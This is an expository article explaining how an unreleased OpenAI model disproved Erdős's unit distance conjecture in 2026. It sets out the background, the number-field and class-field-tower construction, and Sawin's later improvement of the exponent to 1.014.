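# An OpenAI model's disproof of the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture

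## The unit distance problem and what was announced in 2026

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, a question in discrete geometry: given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than n, and for eighty years nobody could prove or disprove this. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved it. OpenAI (2026) described the model as a general-purpose reasoning system without special training for mathematics. Along with the proof, OpenAI released a companion paper in which nine outside mathematicians gave a shorter version of the argument and commented on it.

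In a 2005 book of research problems, Peter Brass, William Moser and János Pach called the unit distance problem perhaps the best-known question in combinatorial geometry and the easiest to explain. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, wrote in the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), that probably everyone in the field had thought about it at some point.

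### Small cases

The function u(n) is the largest possible number of unit-distance pairs among n points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* starts with nine dots on a sheet of paper. Nine dots in a row, spaced an inch apart, give eight pairs. A 3-by-3 grid gives 12, since each of its three rows and three columns holds two. A k-by-k grid has n = k² points and 2k(k−1) pairs, a little under 2n. A 100-by-100 grid, for example, has 10,000 points and 19,800 pairs.

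Nine points can form more unit-distance pairs than they do in the grid. One better arrangement uses three copies of an equilateral triangle of side 1, all facing the same way, placed so that matching corners of the copies form another equilateral triangle of side 1, tilted against the first. Each point is then at distance 1 from four others: two in its own triangle and one in each of the other two copies. This gives 9 × 4 / 2 = 18 pairs. MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem* lists 18 as the maximum. Mathematicians have found exact values of u(n) only up to n = 21, where the maximum is 57.

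Erdős's conjecture was about how fast the maximum number of unit distances grows as n becomes very large. An arrangement that beats the grid by a constant factor, as 18 beats 12, does not contradict it. Popular accounts often misstate the conjecture as a claim that nobody could beat the grid.

### Erdős's grid

The unit distance can be any distance between grid points, not just the grid spacing, because we can rescale the grid to make that distance equal 1. The task is then to find a distance that occurs between as many pairs of grid points as possible.

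In a grid with spacing 1, a step of a units across and b units up has length √(a² + b²). Only the four steps left, right, up and down have length 1. Sixteen steps have length √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight steps because the two numbers can be swapped and either can be negative. Thirty-two steps have length √1105, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways: 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24².

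The effect already appears in the 100-by-100 grid, where a step of a across and b up fits (100−a)(100−b) times. The eight directions for √65 (a step and its reverse join the same pair of points) give 72,144 pairs in total, compared with 19,800 for the distance 1. For √1105, which has sixteen directions, the total is 98,176. It would be 160,000 if every step stayed inside the grid, but a step that goes 33 places in one direction often runs off the edge. In a 1,000-by-1,000 grid the edges matter less, and √1105 yields about 15.3 pairs per point. A larger grid therefore leaves room for longer distances, some of which occur in still more directions.

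The numbers 65 and 1105 are special because of their factors: 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Each of these primes leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and Fermat's two-square theorem guarantees that every such prime is a sum of two squares. An old identity then combines the sums:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)² = (ac + bd)² + (ad − bc)².

Since 5 = 1² + 2² and 13 = 2² + 3², their product, 65, can be written as both 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps, so a product of t different primes of this kind gives 4 × 2^t steps.

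The same count is neater in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole, which form a square grid in the plane. There 5 is no longer prime, because it factors as (1 + 2i)(1 − 2i), and 13 and 17 also split into a number and its mirror image. Each step of length √1105 is a product of one factor from each of the three mirror pairs, multiplied by 1, −1, i or −i, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possibilities.

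How many primes can one afford? The product m must stay below about n, or steps of length √m will not fit into a grid of side √n. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the arithmetic in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. Even the smallest t suitable primes have sizes of roughly t log t, so the logarithm of their product is about t log t as well, and t can reach about log n / log log n. The number of steps is then about 2 to that power, which is the same as n^(log 2 / log log n). Since each step fits about n times, Erdős obtained the lower bound

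u(n) ≥ n^(1 + C/log log n)

for a positive constant C. Tao notes that one may take C as close as one likes to log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

### What the exponent measures

The conjecture is about exponents. For a million points, n^1.014 is about 1.2 million, n^(4/3) is 100 million and n^(3/2) is a billion. There are about 500 billion pairs in total, counting all distances.

The grid's exponent falls towards 1 very slowly as n grows. With C at 0.69, the part above 1 is about 0.26 when n is a million, 0.13 when n is 10^100 and 0.09 when n is 10^1000. Mathematicians write o(1) for any quantity that tends to zero as n grows, so the grid's count, like n log n, has the form n^(1+o(1)). A count of n^1.014 doesn't have this form, because its exponent stays 0.014 above 1. On the formula above, the grid's exponent is larger than 1.014 until n has more than 10^21 digits. But the conjecture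 only concerns what happens as n tends to infinity, so even a tiny fixed surplus is enough to refute it.

In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) distinguishes two versions of what Erdős believed. In the stronger version, the grid's bound n^(1 + C/log log n) is the best possible, apart from the value of C. In the weaker version, u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)), which would allow constructions somewhat better than the grid as long as their exponent also tended to 1 as n grows.

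### Bounds from above

An upper bound on u(n) requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement of n points, whereas a construction gives only a lower bound. Erdős gave the first such argument in 1946. Two different circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so any two of the n points have at most two common neighbours at distance 1. If each point has d such neighbours on average, then each is a common neighbour of about d(d−1)/2 pairs. Summed over all points, this count cannot exceed twice the number of pairs, or n(n−1) in total. Hence d(d−1) is at most 2(n−1), so d grows no faster than √n and u(n) no faster than n^(3/2). For nine points, the same calculation allows at most 20 pairs at distance 1, close to the true maximum of 18.

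In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3. László Székely later found a much shorter proof, which runs roughly as follows. He drew a circle of radius 1 around each of the n points. When two points are at distance 1, each lies on the other's circle, so the points cut the circles into about 2u(n) arcs. He then treated the points as the nodes of a network and the arcs as its edges. Two circles cross at most twice, so the drawing has fewer than n² crossings. But any drawing of a network with n nodes and e edges, where e is well above n, has at least a constant times e³/n² crossings. Together, these bounds imply that e, and therefore u(n), is at most a constant times n^(4/3).

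Nobody has improved that exponent since, and Tao gives a simple reason why it is hard. He replaces the circle with a parabola and counts pairs of points whose vertical difference is the square of their horizontal difference. In a grid about n^(1/3) wide and n^(2/3) high, there are about n^(1/3) such steps, and each joins about n pairs of points, which gives about n^(4/3) pairs in total. The exponent therefore cannot be improved for the parabola. Székely's argument works almost the same way for both curves, so a proof of a better bound for the circle would have to use some property that the parabola lacks.

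### Why nearly everyone believed the conjecture

In early 2026 the exponent of u(n) was known only to lie between 1 and 4/3, as it had been for more than four decades, and most experts expected it to be 1. The simplest reason was that nobody had found a better construction than the 1946 grid. A second reason came from a related problem that Erdős posed in the same paper, which asks how few different distances n points can determine. *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity* (2025) explains how the two problems are connected. No single distance can occur more than u(n) times, so the n(n−1)/2 pairs of points must determine at least n(n−1)/2 divided by u(n) different distances. Erdős's unit distance conjecture would therefore imply that n points always determine at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances, where the exponent tends to 1 as n grows.

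Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved that consequence around 2010, with a bound of a constant times n/log n. This was a large improvement, since others had observed that the older techniques could not get much beyond n^(8/9), according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, admitted in the companion paper that this history had influenced him. Because the unit distance conjecture implied the distinct distances result, which had turned out to be true, he supposed that the stronger statement would also be proved in time. It had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The inference is weak, since a false statement can have true consequences.

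The evidence that sounded most rigorous came from changing the meaning of distance. A norm is a rule for measuring length, and its "unit circle" in the plane can be any closed convex curve that is symmetric about the origin. Matoušek (2010), in *The number of unit distances is almost linear for most norms*, proved that for most norms n points have at most a constant times n log n log log n unit distances. Here "most" means that the exceptions form a negligible set in the topology of all norms. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann (2023), in *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms*, sharpened the bound to n log₂ n, about 20 million pairs for a million points. The maximum can't be much smaller under any norm. If we take k steps of length 1 in general directions and form all n = 2^k sums of some of them, adding or removing a single step moves a point by distance 1, which gives (n/2) log₂ n pairs.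 So for most norms the exponent of n really is 1. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, an entry in a collection of formally stated problems, cites this result as one reason people trusted the conjecture.

Matoušek cautioned that the ordinary circle can have far more unit distances than his bound for most norms allows, so the Euclidean case would need further ideas. The proofs for most norms show that a set with many unit distances forces many linear relations, with rational coefficients, among the unit steps it uses, and that most norms do not allow so many relations. The ordinary circle does allow them. For example, all sixteen steps of length √65 are whole-number combinations of two steps, one across and one up, which is why they fit together in a grid. The theorems about most norms therefore exclude the property that makes Erdős's construction work. The evidence from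 other norms was also mixed, since Pavel Valtr had constructed a norm whose unit circle contains no straight segment and under which n points can have n^(4/3) unit distances, as many as the upper bound permits.

Erdős seems never to have doubted the conjecture, but he offered prizes for either a proof or a disproof of the bound n^(1+o(1)). In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, traces these offers. The prize was $300 in 1982, and by 1995 the sum in print was $500. Erdős also remarked that the bound would be "very difficult to prove" if true. Bloom suspects that most of the work on the problem over the decades aimed to prove the conjecture, with little serious effort to disprove it.

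### From May to July 2026

On 16 April 2026 Bloom put the problem on a list he called "Top 10 Erdős Problems". He made the list in response to people who had concluded from earlier AI solutions to much easier questions that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's team gave the conjecture to the model about two weeks before the announcement.

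The announcement, the proof and the companion paper all appeared on 20 May. A paper by Will Sawin of Princeton, also one of the nine, has the same date. OpenAI's proof established that some fixed surplus exists but did not give its size, and Sawin showed that the result holds with a surplus of 0.014.

The result was in the news again two months later. On Saturday 25 July the news site Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would brief the Trump administration on the company's most powerful model. The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026) followed on 26 July and presented the disproof of "an 80-year-old conjecture" as the centrepiece of the pitch. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Revealing Most Powerful Model to White House This Week* also listed it among the model's main achievements. These reports refer to the result of 20 May, not to a second disproof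 in July, and the "80 years" are counted from 1946. The Next Web's summary gives no date for the result, though the article later says that OpenAI published it in May. On 2 August Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) identified the model that Altman had been previewing as Astra, which was still unreleased.

### What the disproof settled

The Next Web's summary also describes the model as solving "an 80-year-old maths problem", which is accurate for the conjecture and the prize question. Both versions of the conjecture are false. By OpenAI's theorem, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs. This rules out any upper bound of the form n^(1+o(1)), because such a bound would have to hold for every large n.

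Erdős's original question of how large u(n) is remains open. The model's construction comes with no proof that it is the best possible, and Sawin's paper immediately improved on it. The exponent is at least 1.014 by Sawin's result and at most 4/3 by Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter's 1984 bound, which has not changed. This range still allows u(n) to be slightly larger than the count from the old grid or far larger. The model raised the lower bound by keeping Erdős's idea of counting steps of equal length in a grid, but building the grid from number systems far larger than the Gaussian integers.

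## How the disproof works

Erdős used more and more primes in the Gaussian integers. The disproof instead keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems. Alon and colleagues rewrote the model's argument in about four pages. They first show that a high-dimensional lattice with enough vectors of a special kind yields a set of points in the plane with many unit distances. They then find such vectors by a counting argument about factorization. Finally, they use a theorem from the 1960s about infinite groups to show that suitable number systems of every size exist. The argument relies on a few concepts from algebraic number theory, which small examples can illustrate.

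### Number fields and their lattices

A number field is the rational numbers enlarged by a root of a polynomial. Adding √5, a root of x² − 5, gives the field Q(√5), which consists of all numbers a + b√5 with a and b rational. Its degree is 2 because each element is specified by two rational numbers. Adding i as well gives Q(√5, i), whose elements a + b√5 + ci + di√5 are specified by four rational numbers, so its degree is 4. Each field has its own version of the whole numbers, called the algebraic integers. These are the elements that solve a polynomial equation with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In Q(i) they are the Gaussian integers. In Q(√5) they include 2 + √5 and the golden ratio (1 + √5)/2, which solves x² − x − 1 = 0.

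The arithmetic of Q(√5, i) is the same whether we take √5 to be 2.236 or −2.236. Each element of the field therefore has two positions in the complex plane, one for each choice. (Replacing i by −i gives two more, but they are only mirror images.) Number theorists call such a choice a complex embedding. Writing the two positions side by side turns each element into a point with two complex coordinates. For example, √5 − 2 becomes (0.236, −4.236).

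In this larger space the algebraic integers form a lattice, a regular grid of well-separated points, just as the Gaussian integers do in the plane. Their first coordinates alone can be arbitrarily close together. For example, the powers of √5 − 2 are algebraic integers whose first coordinates approach zero while their second coordinates grow in absolute value. The points stay separated because the product of a nonzero algebraic integer's coordinates has absolute value at least 1, so the coordinates can't all be small at once.

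The proof needs numbers that have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. In most fields, a number can have absolute value 1 in one coordinate but not in the others. For example, the polynomial x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 has two roots on the unit circle and two real roots, about 1.72 and 0.58. These four roots are the coordinates of a single field element, whose powers stay on the unit circle in one coordinate but grow without bound in another.

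This cannot happen in a CM field. The CM fields in the proof all consist of a totally real field L, meaning one whose elements have only real positions, together with i. Complex conjugation then simply changes the sign of i, whatever values the square roots in L take. The equation z·z̄ = 1 therefore stays true when √5 becomes −√5. One solution in Q(√5, i) is

w = (15 + 4√5 + (10√5 − 6)i) / 29.

The squares of 15 + 4√5 and 10√5 − 6 add up to 841, which is 29². The squares of 15 − 4√5 and −10√5 − 6 have the same sum, so both coordinates of w lie on the unit circle.

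### Split primes

The number w comes from the prime 29. In the Gaussian integers, 29 = (5 + 2i)(5 − 2i). In Q(√5, i) it has four prime factors:

29 = (1 + √5 + i)(1 + √5 − i)(1 − √5 + i)(1 − √5 − i).

Dividing the first factor by the second gives w. A prime splits completely when it has as many different prime factors as the degree of the field, which is four here. The four factors form two mirror pairs. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives four different products, compared with two in the Gaussian integers. Each product has absolute value √29 in both coordinates.

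In general, if L has degree f, then K = L(i) has degree 2f and its elements have f complex coordinates. A prime that splits completely in K has f mirror pairs of factors, which give 2^f products. So a single prime can give as many steps as we like, as long as it still splits completely as the field grows.

### Class number and root discriminant

Two things get worse as fields grow, and the proof has to control both.

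One is factorization. In the Gaussian integers and in Q(√5, i), every number factors into primes in essentially one way. This fails in Q(√−5), where 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks up further. Number theorists restore unique factorization by factoring ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a set of algebraic integers that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any algebraic integer in the field. The multiples of a single number form an ideal, but some ideals do not arise this way. In Q(√−5), the prime 3 is the product of two mirror-image ideals P and P̄. Neither consists of the multiples of one number, because that would require integers a and b with a² + 5b² = 3, and there are none.

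Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one by a number from the field gives the other. The class number h is the number of classes. It is 1 when factorization is unique, and 2 for Q(√−5). The ideals P and P̄ happen to lie in the same class, because P is P̄ times (2 − √−5)/3. This number has absolute value 1, since 4 + 5 = 9. So even when unique factorization fails, a split prime can yield numbers on the unit circle if some of its ideals share a class. The more classes there are, the less we can count on ideals sharing one.

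The other problem is that the integers of a large field can be sparse, and the discriminant measures how sparse they are. For K = L(i), the lattice of integers has one point per volume of √|discriminant| / 2^f. The Gaussian integers have discriminant −4 and one point per unit of area, while Q(√5, i) has discriminant 400 and one point per 5 units of volume. To compare fields of different degrees, we use the root discriminant, |discriminant|^(1/degree), which is 2 for the Gaussian integers and about 4.5 for Q(√5, i).

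Adding the square roots of more and more primes makes the root discriminant grow without limit. For Q(√5), Q(√5, √13) and Q(√5, √13, √17), it is √5, √65 and √1105, or about 2.2, 8.1 and 33.2. Sometimes, though, a field can be enlarged without increasing its root discriminant. For example, Q(√65) has root discriminant √65, and adding √5 to it gives Q(√5, √13), which has twice the degree and the same root discriminant. A class field tower is a chain of fields built by enlargements like this one, so the root discriminants stay bounded. The tower over Q(√65) stops after one step, but some towers never end, and the proof needs one of those.

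### Why the degree has to grow

A rough count that Tao gives on What's new explains why it pays to fix the primes. Suppose t primes, each of size about T, split completely in a field of degree D, and let m be their product. They have Dt/2 mirror pairs of factors between them, so they supply about 2^(Dt/2) steps of length √m. The lattice has D real dimensions, and a region of it with room for such steps contains about n = T^(Dt/2) points. The number of steps is then

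2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2 / log T).

Both the degree and the number of primes have dropped out of the exponent, and only the size of the primes is left.

Erdős's construction has D = 2, so it can get more points only by using more primes. Because there are only so many small primes, T must then grow, and the surplus log 2 / log T tends to zero. In his remarks in Alon and colleagues, Sawin works out that every fixed CM field gives Erdős's bound again. If the degree of the field grows instead, the primes and the surplus can both stay the same.

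For primes near 101, this count suggests a surplus of 0.15, but it leaves out losses from the class number and the discriminant. These losses can't be ignored, because for primes near 5 the same formula gives 0.43, which is more than the 1/3 that the 1984 upper bound permits. A proof has to show that the gain from splitting exceeds these losses.

### From a lattice to the plane

Suppose Λ is a lattice in the space of points with f complex coordinates. Three positive numbers u, v and s describe it (this u has nothing to do with the function u(n)):

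- At least u^f vectors in Λ have absolute value exactly 1 in every coordinate. These are the unit vectors.
- Every nonzero vector in Λ has at least one coordinate of absolute value s or more, where s is at most 1.
- Λ has at least one point per volume (vs²)^f.

We also need one coordinate, say the first, in which no two points of Λ agree. Lemma 2.1 of Alon and colleagues states that for every R ≥ 2 we then get a set of n points in the plane with E unit-distance pairs, where

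2E ≥ (πuR² / 4vs²)^f and n ≤ (9R² / s²)^f.

The proof uses the window of radius R, which is the set of all points whose coordinates each have absolute value at most R. This window is a product of f discs. After a suitable shift of the lattice, the lattice points in the window will become the planar set.

To bound E from below, we take a smaller window of radius R − 1, with volume (π(R − 1)²)^f. As we slide the lattice around, the average number of its points in this window is the window's volume divided by the volume per point, so some position has at least that many. Since R − 1 is at least R/2, that position puts at least (πR² / 4vs²)^f points in the smaller window. From each of them we can step by any of the u^f unit vectors. The step moves every coordinate by exactly 1, so it ends inside the larger window. Multiplying the two counts gives the bound, and the factor 2 allows for pairs that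 we reach from both ends.

The construction then keeps only the first coordinate of every point in the larger window. Different points stay different, and every step still has length exactly 1. The points may end up close together in the plane, which the problem allows.

A packing argument gives the upper bound on n. We place a product of discs of radius s/2 around each lattice point in the window. These products don't overlap, because any two lattice points are at least s apart in some coordinate. They all fit into a window of radius 3R/2, so comparing volumes bounds n by a product with one factor of (3R/2)² / (s/2)² = 9R²/s² for each coordinate.

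The bound on 2E exceeds the bound on n exactly when πu/4v is greater than 9, or

u > 36v/π.

The number f then cancels out, leaving the exponent log(πuR² / 4vs²) / log(9R² / s²), which is greater than 1.

A single set with an exponent above 1 is easy to find. The Gaussian integers have sixteen steps of length √65. Scaled down so that these steps have length 1, they satisfy the condition with f = 1, u = 16 and v = 1, because 36/π is about 11.5. At R = 2 the lemma gives an exponent of 1.04. But we can only get more points from this lattice by increasing R, and then the exponent falls back towards 1. With lattices that have larger and larger f and the same u, v and s, we can keep R fixed, so the sets grow without limit while the exponent stays the same, as the disproof requires.

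The condition u > 36v/π does not involve s, so the lattice can be extremely fine. It needs to be, because the unit vectors have enormous denominators.

### Finding the unit vectors

The denominators are unavoidable. Leopold Kronecker proved in the nineteenth century that an algebraic integer with all its positions on the unit circle must be a root of unity, such as i or −1, and a number field has only finitely many of those. The theorem doesn't apply to the number w above, which is a fraction with denominator 29. So the lattice has to be the algebraic integers of K divided by some fixed whole number, and we need many numbers on the unit circle that share this denominator.

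Lemma 2.2 of Alon and colleagues uses the pigeonhole principle to produce them. We take distinct prime ideals P₁, P₂, … of K, none of which is the mirror image of itself or another, and choose a positive whole number k_j for each. For each P_j and its mirror image P̄_j, we form a product of k_j factors, each either P_j or P̄_j. The number of copies of P_j can be anything from 0 to k_j, so there are k_j + 1 possible products. Choosing one product for each pair and multiplying them together gives ∏(k_j + 1) different ideals.

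These ideals fall into h(K) classes, so some class contains at least ∏(k_j + 1) / h(K) of them. Fix one ideal in that class. Each of the others equals this ideal times some number α in K. We want the number α/ᾱ, which has absolute value 1 in every coordinate because K is a CM field.

Dividing by the conjugate is necessary because the ideals don't determine α completely. For example, we could multiply α by 2 + √5 without changing the ideals, since 1/(2 + √5) = √5 − 2 is also an algebraic integer. But this would multiply the absolute value of α by 4.24 in one coordinate and by 0.24 in the other. Such real factors cancel in the quotient α/ᾱ. Different ideals still give different quotients, which we can check by comparing how often each P_j divides them.

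For example, the prime 29 in Q(√5, i) has two mirror pairs, so setting k_j = 1 for both gives 2 × 2 = 4 ideals. The class number is 1, so all four ideals lie in the same class and give four unit vectors. Raising both k_j to 9 gives 100 unit vectors. The denominator rises from 29² to 29¹⁸, but all 100 vectors share it.

For a prime p that splits completely in K = L(i), with L of degree f and the same k for every pair, the lemma gives at least (k + 1)^f / h(K) unit vectors. Their common denominator is p^(2k), which does not depend on f. That leaves the class number. A classical theorem of Hermann Minkowski shows that every class contains an ideal of limited size, with a limit that depends on the discriminant, and there are only so many ideals of that size. From results of this kind Alon and colleagues take the bound h(K) ≤ |discriminant of K|, valid from degree 4 upwards. If the root discriminant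 of K is at most r, this means h(K) ≤ r^(2f). So there are at least

((k + 1) / r²)^f

unit vectors, and as long as r stays bounded, we only need to choose k large enough.

The upper bound on the field's class number follows from the root discriminant alone, however many primes split. A prime with so many factors therefore doesn't force the field to have correspondingly many ideal classes, which would cancel the gain. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* shows that the model considered this objection and rejected it for this reason.

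### An endless chain of fields

We still need totally real fields L of larger and larger degree, with bounded root discriminants, in which the same prime always splits completely. Alon and colleagues build their fields by repeatedly adding square roots, and they allow only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to ramify. A prime ramifies when one of its factors repeats, as in 5 = (√5)². Only ramified primes divide the discriminant, and each of these six contributes a factor smaller than itself to the root discriminant, however large the degree. The root discriminant of L is therefore below 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 255,255. Adding i at most doubles it, so r = 510,510 works for every K.

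To see whether there are infinitely many such fields, we combine them all into one field and look at its symmetries, which are the rearrangements of its numbers that preserve sums and products. Q(√5), for instance, has two symmetries. One leaves every number in place, and the other swaps √5 and −√5. A field's symmetries form its Galois group, and if the combined field's group is infinite, the original fields have unbounded degree, so there are infinitely many of them.

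We can show that a group is infinite by counting its generators and relations. Generators are symmetries that combine to give all the others, and relations are equations between the generators that determine the group. Here the smallest possible number of generators equals the number of independent square roots of whole numbers that the fields may contain. There are five: √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33. We can't use √3, because it would make the prime 2 ramify, or √−3, because it isn't real. But we can use the square root of a product of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, which is why the list includes the square roots of 21 = 3 × 7 and 33 = 3 × 11.

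A finite group needs a fair number of relations. The symmetries of Q(√5, √13, √17, √21, √33) form a group of 32 elements with five generators. Five relations make each generator its own inverse, and ten more make each pair of generators commute, for a total of 15. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved a minimum for groups built up from steps of a single prime order, like the ones that arise from adding square roots. If such a group is finite and has d generators, it needs more than d²/4 relations. A group of this kind with five generators and at most 6 relations must therefore be infinite, because 5²/4 is 6.25.

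A theorem of Shafarevich shows that 5 relations are enough here before we require any prime to split. Each prime that we require to split completely adds one more. For every prime p that doesn't ramify, the Galois group contains a symmetry called a Frobenius element, which acts like raising to the p-th power if we ignore multiples of a prime factor of p. The prime splits completely exactly when this symmetry leaves everything in place. In the Gaussian integers, i⁵ = i, so 5 splits, but i³ = −i, so 3 stays prime. We can therefore force a prime to split completely by adding the relation that its Frobenius element does nothing, which discards the fields in which the prime fails to split completely. Number theorists had used this method before for other purposes.

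The extra relation must not remove a generator, since that would lower the threshold. It removes none if the prime already splits completely in the field with the five square roots. Alon and colleagues choose the prime 101. It splits there because 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 are all squares modulo 101; they are the remainders when 45², 35², 44², 18² and 29² are divided by 101. The prime still splits when we add i, because 10² = 100 is congruent to −1 modulo 101. No smaller prime meets all these conditions.

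The group therefore has 5 generators and at most 6 relations. Because 6 is less than 6.25, the group is infinite, so there are fields L of unbounded degree in which 101 splits completely.

This example barely meets the theorem's condition. A second split prime would raise the bound on the number of relations to 7, and the theorem would no longer apply. But the theorem's threshold grows with the square of the number of generators. With ten generators it is 25, which allows fifteen split primes.

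### Why the surplus is so small

Now we can put in the numbers. The unit vectors have denominator 101^(2k), so the lattice consists of the algebraic integers of K divided by 101^(2k), and s = 101^(−2k). The count of unit vectors gives u = (k + 1)/r², and the volume per lattice point gives v = r/2. None of these depends on f. The condition u > 36v/π becomes

k + 1 > 18r³/π,

and for r = 510,510 the right-hand side is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷. Any larger k proves that the conjecture is false.

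Alon and colleagues take the smallest k that satisfies the condition. With R = 2, the exponent is

1 + log(πu / 36v) / log(36 / s²),

which comes to about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The sets involved are correspondingly huge. The common denominator has about 3 × 10¹⁸ digits, and n gains about 6 × 10¹⁸ digits each time f goes up by 1. On the formula for Erdős's grid, the grid stays ahead of this construction until the number of digits of n is itself a number with about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

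The surplus is this small mostly because of the choice of k. Because k is barely large enough, πu/36v exceeds 1 only through rounding up to a whole number, and its logarithm is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹. The formula then divides this by about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. If we double k + 1, the logarithm in the numerator rises to log 2, or 0.69, while the denominator only doubles. The surplus rises to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, some seventeen orders of magnitude more, with no other change to the proof. Further increases in k hardly help, since the best value the formula allows is about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰. The figure of 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ is therefore a poor guide to how many unit distances these fields can produce. Alon and colleagues only needed some fixed surplus, and used the crudest estimates that would give one.

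### The model's original argument

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the model's final answer word for word, together with an edited version. The model's proof also turns unit vectors in a lattice into a planar set, finds those vectors by sorting ideals into classes, and takes its fields from a Golod–Shafarevich tower. But it builds a different tower and uses the split primes differently.

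The model's tower grows by factors of 3. It starts from ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, such as 7, 13 and 19, and a totally real field F of degree 3 in which all of them ramify. For 7 and 13 alone, F has discriminant 91² and is contained in a field of degree 9 with discriminant 91⁶. Both have root discriminant 91^(2/3), about 20.2, so this is another enlargement that leaves the root discriminant unchanged. With ℓ primes, this kind of enlargement multiplies the degree by 3^(ℓ−1), and the Galois group of the tower above F has at least ℓ − 1 generators. All fields in this tower have the same root discriminant as F.

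Alon and colleagues found it unclear why the model had preferred 3-towers to 2-towers, apart from a remark in its reasoning about "nuisances" with 2-towers. OpenAI's longer, rewritten chain of thought makes the reason fairly clear. The model first works through the whole proof with a 2-tower over a real quadratic field. Adding a square root can turn a real field into one that isn't real, as adding i does, so the proof needs extra relations to prevent this and has to keep track of them. This problem doesn't arise in a 3-tower, because complex conjugation is a symmetry that undoes itself when repeated, and a group whose size is a power of 3 contains no such symmetry except the one that does nothing. The model then switched to 3 and repeated the argument. According to Sawin, Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, suggested 2-towers for the simplified proof. They simplify the notation,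 and the theorems that Alon and colleagues cite already ensure that the fields are real.

The model also uses many split primes and takes only the first power of each, so every k_j is 1. It chooses t = ⌊(ℓ − 1)²/100⌋ primes, which supply 2^(tf) ideals when the real field has degree f. The class number is at most H^f for a constant H, and the model needs

t log 2 > log H.

Here log H grows no faster than a constant times ℓ log ℓ, while t grows like ℓ², so the inequality holds once ℓ is large. The splitting conditions also stay below the threshold of about 0.25ℓ² relations, because each of the t primes has three factors in F and so adds three relations, or about 0.03ℓ² in total. With the class-number bound from the companion paper, ℓ = 2,000 would be enough, since t is then 39,960 and t log 2 is about 27,700, compared with about 25,000 for log H.

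Sawin had the idea of using a single split prime after reading the model's proof. In the model's version, more split primes require more ramified primes, which raise the root discriminant and with it the class number, so the proof has to show that the gain from the split primes outweighs this increase. With one prime and a free exponent k, we can fix the tower first and then make k as large as we like. Alon and colleagues call the model's route "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They note that even a proof with many primes could have avoided this trade-off, since earlier work provides towers of bounded root discriminant in which infinitely many primes split completely.

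Any surplus from the model's proof would probably be tiny. The split primes it uses must split completely in a field of degree at least 3^ℓ, so they may be enormous, and the common denominator is the square of their product. The model noted this but treated it as irrelevant.

At one step, however, the model's argument is tighter than the simplified one. Alon and colleagues bound the number of pairs and the number of points separately, and the gap between these estimates leads to the condition u > 36v/π. The model compares the two counts in the same window. On average over all positions of the lattice, the number of ordered pairs is the number of points times the number of unit vectors, reduced only by the share of steps that leave the window. A wide enough window makes that loss as small as we like, so u > 1 is enough. In the example with 101, this lowers the required k + 1 from about 7.6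 × 10¹⁷ to just above r², or 2.6 × 10¹¹. With the best choice of k, the surplus is then about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Sawin compares pairs and points in a similar way and uses sharper estimates in the other steps to reach a surplus of 0.014.

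## Larger exponents, computer-checked proofs and the limits of the method

In all these constructions, raising the degree of the field multiplies both the number of points, n, and the average number of neighbours a point has at distance 1. The surplus depends on how fast the second grows relative to the first. In Sawin's example, each unit of degree adds about 239 digits to n and multiplies the average number of neighbours by about 2,355, or 10^3.37. Dividing 3.37 by 239 gives his surplus of 0.0141. In the construction by Alon and colleagues, each unit of degree adds about 6 × 10¹⁸ digits to n.

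### How Sawin raised the exponent

The simplified proof uses far more points than it needs, because its lattice has to contain every fraction with the common denominator p^(2k). Sawin avoids this by looking inside a single ideal of K for many elements β that share the same value of β·β̄. In each coordinate, these elements all have the same absolute value, so rescaling the coordinates turns them into unit vectors, just as rescaling the square grid did for steps of length √1105. Any ideal will do, because every ideal is a lattice. For a prime p that splits completely, the number of points per unit of degree falls from roughly p^(4k) to p^k. That cuts the number of digits of n to a quarter, which alone would make the surplus about four times as large. But Sawin has to sort the elements by units as well as by ideal classes, which loses at most a factor of 2 per unit of degree.

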